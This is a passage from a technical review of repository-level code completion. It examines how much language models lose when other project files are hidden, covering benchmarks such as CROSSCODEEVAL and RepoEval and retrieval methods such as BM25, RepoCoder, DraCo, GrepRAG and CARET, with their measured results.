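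Other files could still matter a good deal, because CodeGen got 58% of the lines wrong, and all of them were lines where project code could help. The experiment mainly shows how little a three-token model can extract from that code. It can learn that `draw` follows `deck.` only if another file already contains such a call. The definition `def draw(self):` is a different sequence, so it gives the model almost no help in predicting the first call to a method. A large language model with `deck.py` in its prompt does not have this restriction, but van Dam did not test that.

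### What programmers ask for

All of these tests used existing code. Programmers don't ask for help at random places in a file, so measuring the share of requests that depend on other files requires logs of real requests.

*When Code Completion Fails* (Hellendoorn, Proksch and colleagues, 2019) analysed recordings of programmers writing C# in Visual Studio. The recordings contained nearly 200,000 uses of the completion menu. Programmers accepted an entry in 24% of them, and the researchers could reconstruct 15,245 of these accepted completions, from 66 developers.

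For comparison, they deleted random tokens from the same files and asked models to restore them. Of these artificial gaps, 57% were punctuation, which is easy to predict and which Visual Studio doesn't offer to complete. Restricting the test to names made it more realistic but still too easy. An n-gram model with caches had a mean reciprocal rank of 67% on randomly chosen names and 43.5% on the names that programmers had picked from the menu.

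About half of the real completions involved types defined within the project. The C# core library and third-party libraries each accounted for roughly a quarter. Calls to methods in the same project were the largest group, at more than a quarter of all completions. The next table shows mean reciprocal ranks by where the name came from, for the n-gram model with caches and a recurrent neural network that kept learning from earlier completions.

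| Origin of the name | N-gram model with caches | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Same project | 40.5% | 8.3% |
| C# core library | 53% | 44% |
| Third-party library | 41% | 27% |

The network's 8.3% is again mostly due to its fixed vocabulary, since it could not learn new words. The n-gram model could learn them, and without its caches it scored just 4.5% on project names. Over all completions, a cache of the current file alone more than doubled the n-gram model's accuracy, and the other caches added little. This result probably understates the value of other files, because the recordings held only files that the developer had edited or used completion in during about two weeks of observation.

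Calls to project and third-party methods made up 46% of completions but 60% of the time programmers spent in the completion menu. The slowest 10% of all completions accounted for more than half of the total time in the menu. In more than half of method completions, the programmer had not typed any of the name, which suggests that many were looking for a method they did not know or could not remember.

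Izadi, Katzy and colleagues (2024) collected a larger and more recent set of logs for *Language Models for Code Completion*. They released Code4Me, a free editor extension that offered whole-line completions from three small transformers: InCoder, UniXcoder and CodeGPT. All three used the code before the cursor, but only InCoder also used the code after it. More than 1,200 people used the extension over a year, producing over 600,000 valid completions. The researchers scored each suggestion by comparing it with the line as it stood 30 seconds later.

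Izadi and colleagues also examined 1,690 requests by hand. They attributed 66.3% of the failures to limitations of the models and 24.4% to requests in unsuitable places. In the other 9.3%, the request was valid but the developer overwrote the result. The 66.3% covers every kind of model limitation, including poor handling of typing errors, so it can't be read as the share caused by missing context.

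### Estimating the share

If about half of the accepted names in Visual Studio involve project types, at most about half depend on another file in the project. The true share is lower, because a project type can be defined in the current file. The half also includes local variables such as `deck`, if its type is the project's `Deck` class, even though its name already appears in the current file.

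The current file may be enough to complete a name that is defined in another file. CodeGen correctly completed 42% of the lines it was tested on using only the current file, even though project code could help with all of them.

Project method calls, which make up just over a quarter of the total, probably account for most of the real dependence, since programmers often call methods on objects whose classes are in other files. A reasonable guess is that between a tenth and a third of single-name completions depend on other files, but the logs do not establish a lower limit. The logs also cover only one language and leave out requests that the programmer cancelled.

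The share should be higher for whole lines, because one unknown name can make the whole line wrong. If each name had an independent 20% chance of needing another file, a line with three names would have a $1 - 0.8^3 = 49\%$ chance of needing another file. The names in a line are related, so the real figure would probably be somewhat lower. These estimates also exclude other non-local facts, such as library versions and generated code.

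A benchmark made only of cross-file cases can't narrow the estimate. Ding and colleagues, for instance, chose the cases in CROSSCODEEVAL because they depend on other files, so the share there is 100% by construction. Such a benchmark measures how much the extra files help when a completion needs them. The effect on all completions is

$$\text{overall gain} = s\,g + (1-s)\,r,$$

where $s$ is the share that needs another file, $g$ is the gain on those, and $r$ is the change on the rest. Suppose the extra files add 20 percentage points where they are needed and cost 1 point elsewhere by distracting the model. If $s$ is 10%, the overall gain is 1.1 points, and if $s$ is 50%, it is 9.5 points. The benchmark result would be the same 20 points in both cases.

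Measuring $s$ directly would require saving the whole project at each real request and running the same model with and without the other files. Privacy makes that hard. The Visual Studio recordings left out files the developer had not touched, and Code4Me stored the code around the cursor only for users who had agreed.

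## What happens when other files are hidden from the model

To measure what a model loses without other files, researchers pick lines that depend on those files. They run the model with only the current file in the prompt, then again with code from the rest of the project added. Choosing the lines is difficult because a line can mention code from another file and still be easy to guess, for instance when the same call appears a few lines earlier.

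### How CROSSCODEEVAL finds its test cases

Ding and colleagues built CROSSCODEEVAL from 1,002 GitHub repositories, which yielded about 10,000 examples in Python, Java, TypeScript and C#. They found suitable lines by breaking each file's imports and checking what stopped working. Applied to a finished version of the card game, the method goes like this:

1. Find the imports that come from the same project. `game.py` has one, `from deck import Deck`.
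2. Replace that import with an empty class, `class Deck: pass`. The name `Deck` still exists, but it no longer has any methods.
3. Run a static analyser on the altered file. Pylint, a checker for Python, now reports that `Deck` has no member called `draw`.
4. Find the same spot in the original file. Only another file defines the name there, so the line becomes a test case.
5. Put the cursor at a random token earlier in that line. The code before the cursor is the prompt, and the rest of the statement is the answer.

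For the other three languages, compilers replace Pylint. If a file uses the same outside name several times, only the first use counts, because a model could copy the later ones from it. The Python version checks only for missing members, so it can miss a function that the file imports by name. After the swap, a call such as `score(hand)` looks like it creates an object, which does not cause a missing-member error.

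Ding and colleagues then removed duplicates, examples with very little code before the cursor, and examples with answers under 3 or over 30 tokens. They also removed examples whose answer appeared word for word in another file of the project. These rules removed 15% to 20% of the examples. Next, they had StarCoderBase-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, try to complete each example from the current file alone. They deleted the ones it got exactly right, which were fewer than 10%.

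Six members of the team checked 100 Python and 50 Java examples by hand. Nearly all the answers contained a name that required looking at another file, and the checkers thought they could predict only about 2% of the answers from the current file alone.

### Results with and without other files

The main open model in the test was StarCoder, with 15.5 billion parameters. In one condition it received only the code before the cursor. In another, it also received code that a simple word search found in the project's other files. For the last column of the table, the search query also included the correct answer. The model received the results of this search but not the answer itself. No real tool could search this way, but the results suggest how much a better search might help. The figures are exact-match rates.

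| Language | Current file only | With retrieved code | Search also used the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 8.82% | 15.72% | 21.01% |
| Java | 9.96% | 17.48% | 19.92% |
| TypeScript | 6.35% | 8.31% | 11.02% |
| C# | 4.47% | 13.57% | 20.08% |

In Python, StarCoder solved 235 of the 2,665 examples with the current file only and 419 with retrieved code. Ding and colleagues also report that retrieval fixed 376 examples and broke 192, which would leave only 43 that StarCoder solved both times. Two unrelated runs would share about 37 by chance. StarCoder should solve most of the easy lines both times, and three CodeGen models show the same chance-level overlap, so the examples may have been matched incorrectly between runs. That error would not affect the totals of 235 and 419.

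In *Better Call Grep*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the same Python set with only the current file. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much larger model than StarCoder, scored 15.57%, nearly double StarCoder's 8.82%, and Qwen3-Coder-Plus scored 17.45%. The comparison with StarCoder is rough because the two teams used different prompts. The test repositories have also been public since 2023, and Wang and colleagues cannot rule out that the newer models trained on them. No one seems to have published a current-file-only score for the strongest models of late 2026.

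Much higher scores on this benchmark are easy to misread. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists three models at about 49% on the Python set, but their prompts almost certainly included code from other files. The same report gives Qwen2.5-Coder-7B 42.4%, but that model scored 3.05% when Wu, Jahangirova and colleagues (2026) gave it only the current file in *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?*

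### Compressing the other files

Retrieved code takes up space in the prompt, so CoCoMIC, an earlier system by Ding and colleagues, compresses it. The import-based finder collects up to 128 pieces of the project, such as functions and classes. The model processes up to 128 tokens of each piece, followed by a special summary token, and keeps only the numbers it computed for the summary token. While it writes the completion, every layer can attend to these summaries as well as to the current file. Up to 16,384 tokens of project code therefore take up the space of 128 tokens.

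The team trained a CodeGen model with 350 million parameters on Python packages and tested it on 6,888 prompts from other packages.

| What the model received | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Current file only | 15.97% |
| Also 128 tokens of project code as plain text | 17.00% |
| Also summaries of random pieces of the project | 15.68% |
| Also summaries of pieces one link from the imports | 18.47% |
| Also summaries of pieces up to two links away | 21.39% |

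The rise from 15.97% to 21.39% is 5.4 percentage points, or a relative gain of 33.94%, which is the paper's headline figure. Random pieces did not help at all, so the gain must come from what the relevant pieces contain and not from having more input. The plain-text version is a weaker comparison because it had room for less than a hundredth as much project code.

CoCoMIC also shows that a small model can make poor use of the context it has. The current file alone contained 75% of the names in the correct answers, and adding the pieces from the finder raised this to almost 96%, but the model still got 79% of the lines wrong. Some names may have been lost in compression, and a correct line takes more than correct names, but missing names cannot account for most of those errors.

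When the team took the summaries away, the model trained with them did 5% to 7% worse, in relative terms, than one trained on the current file alone.

### Filling in the arguments of a call

A model can choose the right function and still pass it the wrong arguments. In *Better Context Makes Better Code Language Models*, Pei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested this by having models write the complete argument list for function calls in popular Python packages, which they installed with all their dependencies. For each call, a language server located the function's definition, and the team collected other calls to the same function in the project.

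The test set contained 49,085 calls from 145 projects. Pei and colleagues made sure no test project depended on a training project, or vice versa, so a model could not learn a test library's functions from the training examples. The table gives exact-match rates for CodeT5-base (223 million parameters) after training on this task with each kind of context.

| Added to the surrounding function | Code before the call | Code before and after the call |
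|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.16% | 56.59% |
| The function's definition | 52.66% | 60.22% |
| Other calls to the function | 58.95% | 65.57% |
| Both | 61.59% | 67.59% |

Other calls to the function helped more than its definition. This was also true of four models that had never seen such additions in training, whose scores rose by an average of 1.6 points with the definition and 9.3 points with other calls. Part of the gain comes from copying the arguments of a similar call. To measure this, Pei and colleagues took a model trained with definitions only and replaced its answer with the arguments of the most similar call whenever the similarity was high enough. That raised its score from 52.66% to 56.26%. A model trained to use the other calls reached 61.59%, so copying accounts for about 40% of the gain.

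The definition helped more than other calls did in producing arguments that fit the called function's parameters. With only the surrounding function as context, 89% of CodeT5-base's argument lists fit. Adding the definition raised this to 98%, while adding other calls raised it to 95%. This measure matters because it doesn't require the arguments to match the original programmer's wording.

However, the "nothing" condition hid the rest of the current file as well as other files, leaving the model only the function around the call. Some of the definitions and other calls that the team added came from the current file, so the gains probably overstate how much other files help.

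Hidden library code causes the same kind of mistake. In an example from *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026), a model whose prompt included a library's import but not its source code wrote an argument called `base_url`. The argument was named `baseurl` in the installed version of the library, so the program crashed. When the prompt included the library's source code, the model wrote the correct name.

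### RepoBench and RepoEval

Two other benchmarks from 2023 choose their test lines differently. RepoBench, which covers Python and Java, sorts them by how much help the current file offers. According to *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (2026), some lines are the first in their file to use code from a particular other file. Others are later uses of such code, where the model may be able to copy an earlier use. The rest use no code from other files, so they can help test whether extra context distracts the model.

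RepoEval covers only Python. It has three kinds of task, which *AlignCoder* (2026) lists as single lines, calls to a programming interface and whole function bodies. The line tasks represent general coding, so many of them do not need context from another file. Ding and colleagues criticise RepoEval for drawing on only 16 repositories, mostly research code.

Wu and colleagues ran models with 6 to 9 billion parameters on both RepoEval and CROSSCODEEVAL, and comparing the results shows how much the choice of lines matters. All the models received the code before and after the cursor. The last column gives the average for the best of four ways of splitting files into searchable pieces.

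| Python test | Current file only | With retrieved code |
|---|---|---|
| RepoEval, lines | 43.80% | 56.91% |
| RepoEval, interface calls | 34.13% | 46.23% |
| CROSSCODEEVAL | 9.14% | 28.40% |

The two benchmarks used partly different models, but that can't explain the gap in the middle column. Three of the four models behind the RepoEval averages scored below 3.1% on CROSSCODEEVAL without retrieval, so Wu and colleagues left them out of the CROSSCODEEVAL average. Other files still added 12 to 13 points on RepoEval. The benefit therefore doesn't come only from CROSSCODEEVAL's selection, though selection makes it look larger.

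### How far to trust the scores

Deleting every example StarCoderBase-1B could solve also affects the scores. As a rough illustration, suppose the team deleted 10% of the Python examples, and StarCoder-15.5B would have solved all of those with or without other files. Putting them back would raise its current-file score from 8.8% to 17.9% and its score with retrieval from 15.7% to 24.1%. The gain from retrieval would fall only slightly, from 6.9 points to 6.2, but retrieval would improve the score by a factor of 1.3 instead of 1.8. Claims that other files "double" or "triple" accuracy on this benchmark therefore depend heavily on the filter, while gains in percentage points depend on it less.

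One of the filters may have the opposite effect, making retrieval do worse here than it would in practice. Ding and colleagues dropped answers that appear word for word elsewhere in the project, which a search could simply find, but real projects do repeat code.

Exact match lowers all the scores because it counts equivalent code as wrong, especially in longer answers. In *Evaluating and Achieving Controllable Code Completion in Code LLM* (2026), Qwen2.5-Coder-3B matched 64.9% of RepoEval's lines but only 12.3% of its function bodies. Some answers in CROSSCODEEVAL also contain long messages to the user, which a model couldn't predict even with all of the project's code.

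Copying a project's style doesn't seem to be the main reason other files improve exact match. Such copying is a more serious worry because it could exaggerate the benefit of other files. When a model copies the team's habits, such as whether they name their arguments, exact match rises without the code becoming more correct. But if that were the main effect, the match on names should have improved less than exact match. With retrieved code, the share of StarCoder's Python completions with all the right names rose by 9 points, from 15.7% to 24.8%, while exact match rose by 6.9 points.

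To keep test code out of the models' training data, Ding and colleagues used only repositories created between March and June 2023 and excluded any with a file identical to one in The Stack, a large public collection of code for training models. Neither step catches old code that someone has copied into a new project and edited slightly. *BenchChecker* (2026) presents a method for detecting whether a model has trained on a given repository, and its results show that such copying happens. The method wrongly flagged some projects created after the training data ended, and in 90% of these cases the cause was reused older code.

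The dates no longer offer much protection against leakage for models trained since 2023. RepoEval's repositories are older still, created from January 2022 on, according to *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation* (2024). A model that has memorised `deck.py` can write `draw` without seeing the file, which raises its current-file score and leaves less for retrieval to add. Leakage is therefore more likely to shrink the measured effect of missing files than to produce it.

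Papers do not all use the same examples from CROSSCODEEVAL. Wu and colleagues found that 27% of its Python examples came from repositories or versions that are no longer public, which left them with 1,937. *CARET* lists 2,124 examples, while *Better Call Grep* uses the full 2,665. Small differences between scores from different papers therefore mean little.

### Missing context or model size?

These results could suggest that models fail on such lines mainly because they lack context, not because they are too small. CROSSCODEEVAL allows a direct test because Ding and colleagues ran CodeGen models of several sizes with and without retrieved code. The table shows exact-match scores for Python.

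| Model | Current file only | With retrieved code |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350M | 2.70% | 6.98% |
| CodeGen-16.1B | 6.87% | 12.46% |

The small model with retrieved code did as well as a model 46 times its size without it, even though the retrieved code was at most 512 tokens from a basic word search. The large model gained slightly more from retrieval than the small one did. On this evidence, model size and context matter about equally, and each makes the other more useful.

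Pei and colleagues found stronger evidence that context helps. CodeT5-small, with 60 million parameters, got 59.2% of argument lists right when given definitions and other calls. A CodeGen model with 355 million parameters, also trained on the task, got 47.5% right from the surrounding function alone. All these models are tiny by current standards.

There is a limit to what a model can guess from the visible text, but few models come close to using every clue in a file, so larger models can still do better without other files. Progress has been slow, however. With only the current file, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 15.57%, about the same as the 15.72% that StarCoder scored in 2023 with retrieved code. Newer training doesn't reliably help either. Wu and colleagues tried five models on CROSSCODEEVAL without retrieval. The newest, Qwen3.5-9B from February 2026, had the lowest score, 2.43%, and the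 oldest, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B from 2023, had the highest, 10.43%. Wu and colleagues suspect that the newer models are less adapted to this style of completion, so missing names may not be the only reason for their low scores.

These results still don't show that missing context is the main cause of failures. Even when the search query included the answer, the added code reduced StarCoder's failures in Python by only 13%. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the best search method Wang and colleagues tried reduced failures by 32%. In the remaining cases, the search may have missed the right code, the model may have failed to use it or used it incorrectly, or exact-match scoring may have counted a good answer as a failure. Search was clearly part of the problem for StarCoder, since including the answer in the query raised its score by another 5 points.

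## How well different search methods find the relevant code

A completion tool has to search for code without already having its name. For example, it needs `deck.py` mainly to find the name `draw`, so it can't use that name as the query. It has to build the query from the unfinished code, and search methods differ mainly in which part of that code they use.

### Matching similar text

The simplest methods are word searches like the one Ding and colleagues used, often with overlapping blocks of code, called windows. One measure of how closely a window resembles the query is Jaccard similarity. If $S_q$ is the set of tokens in the query and $S_c$ is the set in a window, it is

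$$J = \frac{|S_q \cap S_c|}{|S_q \cup S_c|},$$

the share of all their tokens that the two have in common. A shared `self` counts as much as a shared `Deck`, although almost every Python class contains `self`.

BM25, a standard formula from text search engines, gives rare words more weight. In its usual form, a window $c$ gets the score

$$\sum_{t \in q} \text{idf}(t)\,\frac{f(t,c)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,c)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,|c|/L\right)}.$$

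Here $f(t,c)$ is the number of times the word $t$ occurs in the window, $|c|$ is the window's length, $L$ is the average length, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants. The factor $\text{idf}(t)$ is large for words that few windows contain.

Both measures find code that looks like the current code. This works well if another file already has code that plays a turn of the same game, because that code probably contains the right call. But a class definition seldom looks like the code that uses the class. `deck.py` shares only a few words with `game.py`, and if the project has ten other games, their files may all rank above `deck.py`.

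### Drafting first and searching again

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *RepoCoder*, add the model's own guess to the query. For a single line, the procedure is:

1. Search with the last 20 lines before the cursor and put up to ten windows in the prompt, with the most similar one last.
2. Let the model write a draft.
3. Search again with the last 10 lines before the cursor and up to 10 lines of the draft.
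4. Let the model write the completion from the new results, and repeat if there is time.

An incorrect draft can still help the search. In one of the paper's examples, the model calls a function with plausible but incorrect arguments. The second search then finds the function's definition, and the model corrects the arguments. But an incorrect draft can also mislead the search. If the model drafts `self.deck.deal()`, the new query includes `deal`, a word that doesn't appear in `deck.py`.

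The table shows exact match for GPT-3.5-Turbo on RepoEval, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built for this work.

| Searches | Lines | Interface calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.56% | 34.06% |
| One | 55.31% | 47.69% |
| Two | 56.81% | 49.19% |
| Three | 57.00% | 49.44% |
| One, with the correct answer in the query | 57.75% | 50.13% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the first search. Even including the answer in the query adds only about 2.4 points to the first search's score, so a better draft could not have helped much more on these tasks. When Wang and colleagues reran the methods for *CARET*, RepoCoder scored below a single BM25 search on interface calls for five of six models. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B scored 40.17% with BM25 and 33.33% with RepoCoder.

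Generating the draft also takes time. *Dataflow-Guided Retrieval Augmentation for Repository-Level Code Completion* (Cheng, Wu and Hu, 2024) reports that, with the small CodeGen-350M model, RepoCoder took about 4.1 seconds to prepare a prompt, while one text search took 13 milliseconds. The paper also introduces DraCo, a faster alternative to RepoCoder.

### Tracing where a value came from

DraCo looks for the definitions behind the variable at the cursor. One of its test cases ends like this:

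```
newSignal = signal.getSignalByName(newChannelName)
newSignal.
```

The variable `newSignal` gets its value from the method `getSignalByName`. The file declares `signal` as a `RecordSignal`, a class imported from another file in the project. In that file, `getSignalByName` has the declared return type `Signal`, so DraCo puts the class `Signal` in the prompt. With that class in the prompt, CodeGen2.5-7B wrote the correct call, `setSignalTypeFromTypeStr()`, whereas without it the model assigned a value to `channel`, an attribute that `Signal` doesn't have.

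To do this quickly, DraCo builds a graph of the project's files, classes, functions and variables in advance. The links record assignments, references, declared types, inheritance, and names introduced by Python's `with` and `except` statements. When the programmer needs a completion, DraCo analyses only the unfinished file and follows the links from there. An editor's member list depends on similar tracing, but DraCo only has to collect code that is likely to help, not identify one exact type.

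On the Python part of CROSSCODEEVAL, StarCoder-15.5B scored 8.71% without retrieval, 26.27% with one text search, 29.12% with RepoCoder and 34.67% with DraCo. The text search score was much higher than the 15.72% that Ding and colleagues measured, probably because the retrieved code could fill about half of an 8,000-token prompt instead of 512 tokens. DraCo's score fell to 28.82% when Cheng and colleagues switched off its tracing and kept only the imports. DraCo took 40 milliseconds to prepare a prompt, not counting the time to build the graph.

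DraCo needs something to trace, such as an object at the cursor. The CROSSCODEEVAL examples that Cheng and colleagues used always provide one, because the code stops after a dot. They also collected 6,461 Python completions, many of which stop partway through a name. The partial name gives a text search like RepoCoder a better clue, and StarCoder scored almost the same with RepoCoder (46.26%) as with DraCo (46.49%). In RepoEval, the model has to write a whole new line, so there is no object at the cursor. In the *CARET* experiments, DraCo raised DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B's score on RepoEval's interface calls from 25.33% to only 25.47%, while BM25 raised it to 35.37%.

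### Comparing structure and training the search

GraphCoder also builds a graph, but uses it mainly to compare pieces of code. According to Wang and colleagues in *Better Call Grep*, GraphCoder first makes a shortlist by text similarity, then ranks it by similarity of structure, so code with a similar loop may move up.

*RLCoder* (2024) trains the search program by reinforcement learning, which strengthens choices that lead to a high numerical reward. The program chooses which snippets to retrieve, and its reward depends on how well they help a language model predict the correct code. This is measured with a weighted form of perplexity. Perplexity is cross-entropy converted into a number of equally likely tokens, so 3 bits correspond to a perplexity of 8. A lower perplexity means that the model gives the correct code a higher probability, so the reward is higher. The correct code comes from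 existing projects, so nobody has to label snippets as useful by hand.

### Letting the model choose the search words

Programmers often look for a definition with grep, a command that finds every line containing a given text. GrepRAG, the method in *Better Call Grep*, has a language model do the same with ripgrep, a fast version of the command. It works in five steps:

1. The model reads the code before the cursor and writes about ten search commands.
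2. Ripgrep runs them on the project's files and returns the matching lines with some code around them.
3. BM25 ranks the results by their similarity to the unfinished code.
4. The program takes the top half of the list and merges snippets that overlap or lie next to each other in the same file.
5. The ten best snippets go into the prompt, up to 4,096 tokens.

For `game.py`, suitable commands might be:

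```
rg -A 20 "class Deck"
rg "self\.deck\."
rg "def play_turn"
```

Wang and colleagues also tested a plain version that ranks by Jaccard similarity without merging anything. The table gives results for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on CROSSCODEEVAL's Python examples. RepoFuse, one of the other methods, combines similar snippets with code it finds through imports.

| Method | Exact match | Average search time |
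|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 15.57% | none |
| GraphCoder | 19.44% | 0.26 s |
| BM25 | 24.99% | 0.15 s |
| RepoFuse | 27.50% | 1.64 s |
| RLCoder | 36.59% | not reported |
| Plain grep | 38.61% | 0.02 s |
| GrepRAG | 42.29% | 0.02 s |

The order was the same in Java, where GraphCoder reached 25.20%, RLCoder 39.46% and GrepRAG 43.15%.

One of the Python cases is almost identical to the card game. In a poker program, the correct call is `draw()` on `self.deck`, and the class `Deck` is in another file, `deck.py`. GraphCoder ranked unrelated logging code first and the class ninth, with part of the class cut off. A search for `Deck` found both the definition and places where the program creates a deck.

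Wang and colleagues examined 381 of the model's commands to see what it searches for. About 41% looked for a method name, 36% for a class name and 18% for a variable. Nearly a quarter contained wildcards, which let the model find names it knows only in part. For example, `class.*ConfigModel` finds `DataConfigModel`, which the model can use as an example when writing a similar class.

Wang and colleagues also looked at the 161 Python cases that only plain grep solved. In 73% of GraphCoder's failures on these cases, the text similarity stage dropped the needed code before GraphCoder compared any structure. The figure was 69% for RLCoder and 65% for RepoFuse. In the remaining cases, the code was in the results but the completion was still wrong, which they attribute to poor ranking.

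These percentages probably overstate the problem. Wang and colleagues treated whatever grep retrieved as the needed code, and counted another method as failing unless it found more than 80% of those lines. A method could therefore find the `Deck` class and still fail because it missed irrelevant lines that grep had retrieved.

GraphCoder did do well on interface calls in ten larger Python projects, where it scored 40.60%, well above plain grep's 35.75% and practically level with GrepRAG's 40.70%. DraCo, which was not in this comparison, scored about twice as high as BM25 on CROSSCODEEVAL for most of the *CARET* models, while GraphCoder was about level with BM25. Graph-based search can therefore work well, but on lines that need a particular definition, following links to that definition works much better than looking for code with a similar shape.

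### What a word search misses

Plain grep failed in 362 Python cases that at least one other method solved. In 71.5% of those cases, grep had found the useful code but the completion was still wrong. Common names such as `init`, `config` and `run` brought in many irrelevant snippets. Separate commands also returned overlapping pieces of the same file, which wasted space in the prompt and sometimes placed a variable's use before its definition.

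Merging the pieces alone raised exact match from 38.61% to 41.93%, while switching the ranking method from Jaccard to BM25 raised it only to 39.12%.

In the other 28.5% of these cases, the searches never found the code. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to implicit dependencies, where nothing in the visible code points to the code it depends on. Suppose a file contains only this:

```
def play_turn(pile):
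    card = pile.
```

Another file passes a `Deck` to this function, but the word `Deck` doesn't appear in this file. A search for `pile` may find other variables with that name and miss the `Deck` class. DraCo would have trouble too, since the file doesn't show where `pile` comes from.

### Search time in small and large projects

Most Copilot suggestions appear in under 400 milliseconds, which leaves little time for the search. Wang and colleagues timed single searches in projects of different sizes.

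| Project | Lines of code | BM25 | GraphCoder | Ripgrep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| devchat | 3,200 | 0.04 s | 0.31 s | not given |
| diffusers | 82,100 | 3.0 s | 6.9 s | 0.40 s |
| FloatingPoint | 753,900 | 53.8 s | 50.5 s | 1.45 s |

Building GraphCoder's graph for diffusers took another 91 seconds. The BM25 times look unusually long. A search engine normally prepares an index of which snippets contain each word, so it doesn't have to score the whole project for every query. In the *CARET* experiments, a BM25 query took 0.10 seconds and DraCo's search took 0.12 seconds, not counting preparation. Those tests used other projects, so the times aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the long BM25 times come partly from the implementation.

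The slowest part of GrepRAG is the model that writes the search commands. On CROSSCODEEVAL, the whole procedure took about five seconds before the completion began, including network delays, but running ripgrep took only 0.02 seconds of that.

To shorten this delay, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, on commands that Claude Opus 4.5 had written. The small model writes only the search words, and a fixed template supplies the rest of each command. This cut the time to between 1.4 and 2 seconds. Exact match on the Python part of CROSSCODEEVAL fell from 42.29% to 40.15%, but on interface calls in the larger Python projects it rose from 40.70% to 44.90%. Even this version is too slow for most inline completion. An editor could avoid the delay by searching for names at the cursor without using a model, but it could miss other relevant code that a model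 might have searched for.

### Combining searches and checking several answers

In *Better Call Grep*, 1,391 of the 2,665 Python examples were solved by at least one method, but only 294 were solved by all five retrieval methods. A tool that always picked the right method for each example would solve 52%, compared with 38.61% for plain grep, the best of the five.

CARET tries to use some of this difference by preparing two sets of search results. One usually combines DraCo's tracing with exact-name searches, and the other comes from BM25. The model writes ten completions using the set that did better in a small trial. If all ten differ, it writes ten more using the other set, and CARET continues with the group whose completions agree more with each other.

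Agreement among the ten completions is a good sign of correctness. When at least nine were the same, that completion was right in 72% to 89% of cases, depending on the benchmark. When at most two were the same, the most common one was right in only 2% to 8% of cases.

If at least eight agree, CARET returns that answer. Otherwise, it checks each different candidate $c_i$ against the code after the cursor:

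$$r_i = \log P(\text{code after the cursor} \mid \text{code before the cursor}, c_i).$$

Suppose the next line in the card game is `print(card.suit)`. It makes sense after `card = self.deck.draw()`, but not after `card = self.deck.remaining()`, which returns a number, so a model should give the line a higher probability after the first candidate. The final score is 75% this measure and 25% the share of votes, after rescaling both.

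Wang and colleagues tested six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters on three sets of Python tasks. CARET improved exact match in all 18 combinations of model and task set, by an average of 10.8 points over a single attempt with both sets of search results in one prompt. That baseline worked badly for most of the larger models. The average gain was about 6.3 points over the best method without repeated sampling in each combination, and only 2.0 on CROSSCODEEVAL. A simple majority vote among ten completions scored 5.3 points lower than CARET.

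Most of the gain came from sampling and checking. For DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, switching off the choice between searches lowered exact match by at most 0.25 points. For the other five models, switching it off lowered exact match by 0.6 to 1.6 points on RepoEval's line-completion task and made almost no difference elsewhere.

The check against later code would probably help current tools less, because the models in the test couldn't see the code after the cursor, while fill-in-the-middle models get it in the prompt. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested StarCoderBase-7B with and without that code in *Impact-driven Context Filtering For Cross-file Code Completion*, providing retrieved code in both cases. Adding the code after the cursor raised exact match on RepoEval's line completions from 48.94% to 58.56% in a single attempt.

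CARET saves time by processing the long prompt once for all ten completions. On an H100, a powerful data-centre chip, one answer still took 2.2 seconds with the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 4.5 seconds with the 7-billion-parameter ones.

### Snippets that mislead the model

Adding search results to the prompt can make completions worse. In the *CARET* tests, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B completed 31.25% of RepoEval's lines from the current file alone, but only 27.00% when the prompt also included the results of both searches. The extra snippets may have interfered with the model's predictions or displaced useful code from the current file.

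Li and colleagues measured the effect of each snippet separately by comparing the probability that StarCoderBase-3B assigned to the correct code with and without the snippet. They counted a snippet as helpful if it improved the log-probability by more than 10%, and as harmful if it worsened the log-probability by more than 5%. Of the snippets that a text search returned for RepoEval's interface calls, 15% were helpful and 5.6% were harmful. The harmful snippets affected about a fifth of the test cases.

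Removing only the harmful snippets raised exact match from 47.27% to 49.96%. Removing only the neutral ones left it almost unchanged, at 47.02%, so irrelevant code had little effect as long as it wasn't misleading.

A real tool can't use this test, because it requires the correct answer. Li and colleagues therefore trained models to predict which snippets would help and to drop the rest, a method they call CodeFilter. It shortened the retrieved part of the prompt by about 80%. On RepoEval lines whose search results included a harmful snippet, StarCoderBase-7B scored 17.13% without retrieval, 16.39% with all ten snippets and 29.28% with CodeFilter. Some of that improvement may come from the training, which also taught the model to complete code.

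Scoring snippets one at a time can miss those that work only together. Suppose one snippet shows that `Deck` inherits from `CardPile`, and another shows that `CardPile` has a method called `draw`. Either may be useless alone, so a filter could drop both. Huo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *REPOSHAPLEY*, address this with the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit among members of a group. For snippet $i$ out of a set $D$ of $K$ snippets, it is

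$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $v(S)$ is the improvement that the set $S$ brings. This is the average amount that snippet $i$ adds if the snippets arrive in random order. If the two card game snippets bring an improvement of 1 together and 0 separately, each adds 1 when it arrives second and 0 when it arrives first, so each gets a value of 0.5.

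Ten snippets can form 1,024 sets, too many to test with a large model. Huo and colleagues instead estimate each set's value, $v(S)$, from the effects of its individual snippets, using a formula with diminishing returns. They use the resulting Shapley values to propose promising sets, add some pairs and triples, and run the model on about 18 sets per case. The best set becomes a training example for a filter.

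The estimate has the same weakness as the older method, since two snippets with no effect alone also have no estimated effect together. Without the trial runs, StarCoderBase-1B's exact-match score on RepoEval's line-completion task fell from 61.34% to 38.50%, below its score without retrieval. A filter trained on single-snippet scores reached 58.45%.

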